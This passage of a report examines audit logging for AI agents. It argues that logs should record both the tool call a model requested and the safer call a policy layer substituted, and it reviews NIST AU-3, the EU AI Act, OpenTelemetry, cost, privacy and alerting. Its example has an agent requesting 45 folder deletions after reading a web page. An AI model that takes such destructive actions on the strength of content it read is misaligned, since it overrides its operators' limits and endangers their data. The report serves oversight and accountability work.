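Their evidence for the whole framework is fairly thin. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Those findings are concerning, but they don't measure how well the projects keep records. All the evidence comes from the group's own tools, and the group hasn't yet carried out a complete audit that meets all five conditions.

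They also tested a way to recover information after logs go missing. It hides statistical signals in the text that agents write, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. With all agent names removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the text correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. But no such method can restore a field that the system never recorded, such as a tool name that the layer overwrote.

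### Requirements in standards and law

Neither the US security standard nor the EU law below explicitly requires recording the name of the requested tool separately from that of the executed one. OpenTelemetry's conventions have a place for the requested call, but recording it there is optional.

| Source | What it covers | Requested name as a separate item? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control AU-3 | Six kinds of information in each audit record | No |
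| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logging in high-risk AI systems | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | How long to keep those logs | No |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Common names and formats for technical records | Optional, as part of the message content |

SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control on audit records, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces. A record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The guidance in Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* gives examples such as user identifiers, file names, and whether the event succeeded.

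An entry stating that `files-agent` successfully ran `quarantine_folder` on `/srv/reports/2024` at 14:02 on the file server, for employee 3391, could meet all six requirements without mentioning the deletion originally requested. An operator can solve this by recording the request as a separate event. The control would then apply to both entries but wouldn't require a link between them, so the operator has to add the call identifier.

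Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article lists specific fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems.

Article 12 arguably still requires logging the requested call sometimes. If a high-risk system requests 45 deletions after reading a web page, that looks like a risk the logs should help to identify, and a log of only the quarantines that replaced them would hide it. But this is an interpretation, and a regulator or court might accept other evidence. The appliedAI Institute's guide to the Act, *record keeping*, notes that the law gives no specific guidance on which data to record and recommends deciding this from the system's purpose and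 a risk assessment.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI systems work together in high-risk settings. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. When a tool call is replaced, this supports recording who approved the substitution rule and who learned of the change.

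The Act's logging duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III areas. An agent that helps choose job applicants may therefore be covered, but one that tidies an office drive probably isn't.

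The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (*Article 19*) and organisations that use them (*Article 26*) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. Users must keep them for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Even where the Act doesn't apply, the operator should keep the record longer than the quarantined data. If it deletes both after 30 days, it loses the evidence just as the data becomes unrecoverable.

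OpenTelemetry comes closest to covering the requested call. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* allow a trace to include the model's messages, with the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call. This content is opt-in, so a system can follow the conventions without recording it. The conventions are still in development and may change.

When message content is being recorded, the model's original output should contain `delete_folder`, while the conversation sent back to the model in the next step may contain `quarantine_folder` if a hook has renamed the call. A reviewer could detect the substitution by comparing the two, but wouldn't know which rule caused it. Adding the requested name, executed name and rule as separate fields is easier.

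In Shah and Kathrotia's test, records in OpenTelemetry's format exposed 23.3% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless runs, partly because they kept no lasting record of approvals. Shah and Kathrotia's own format did much better, and they note that operators can send records in that format through existing tracing tools. An operator therefore doesn't have to replace OpenTelemetry to keep both the original call and the safer one. At its fuller settings, Kubernetes' audit log already stores an original request alongside later changes.

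### Cost, privacy and unread logs

Keeping the requested call usually adds little storage or delay. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 711 bytes for each record of an action, and a median delay of about 22 microseconds. At that size, the records for the example week would take up about 0.7 megabytes. The requested name and arguments in the folder example take up only about 100 bytes.

Large arguments take more storage. If an agent writes a whole file and the layer changes one line, keeping both versions roughly doubles the space needed. The layer can save space by storing one version and the differences, or by marking a call as "unchanged" when both versions are the same. It should write this marker explicitly, because a missing value could also mean that the layer failed to capture the request. Screenshots are much larger, and a run with a thousand of them can require gigabytes.

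Privacy is a more serious objection. An audit log gathers sensitive information in one place, including what people tried to do but didn't. Nian and colleagues recommend recording only what the policies need, and redacting or encrypting the rest. They acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the legal principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown which privacy methods leave enough information for an audit.

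An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. For example, the tool names, rule and times might stay for a year, while the full arguments stay for six months in a restricted store. The hash chain should then contain only a keyed hash of the arguments, so that the operator can erase the arguments later without breaking the chain.

People often don't read logs, and a record that nobody checks prevents no harm while the agent is running. Software can do the checking by comparing the two names. If the operator set an alert for the fifth replaced deletion in a session, it would go off once in the example week, in session 218, with 40 of the 45 requests still to come. The other seven sessions each had only one replaced deletion, so they wouldn't trigger it.

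Someone still has to respond to the alerts, and a threshold that is too low will produce so many alerts that people ignore them. Reviewing a few replaced calls each month would help with problems that no threshold catches, such as the five users who needed disk space but got a quarantine.
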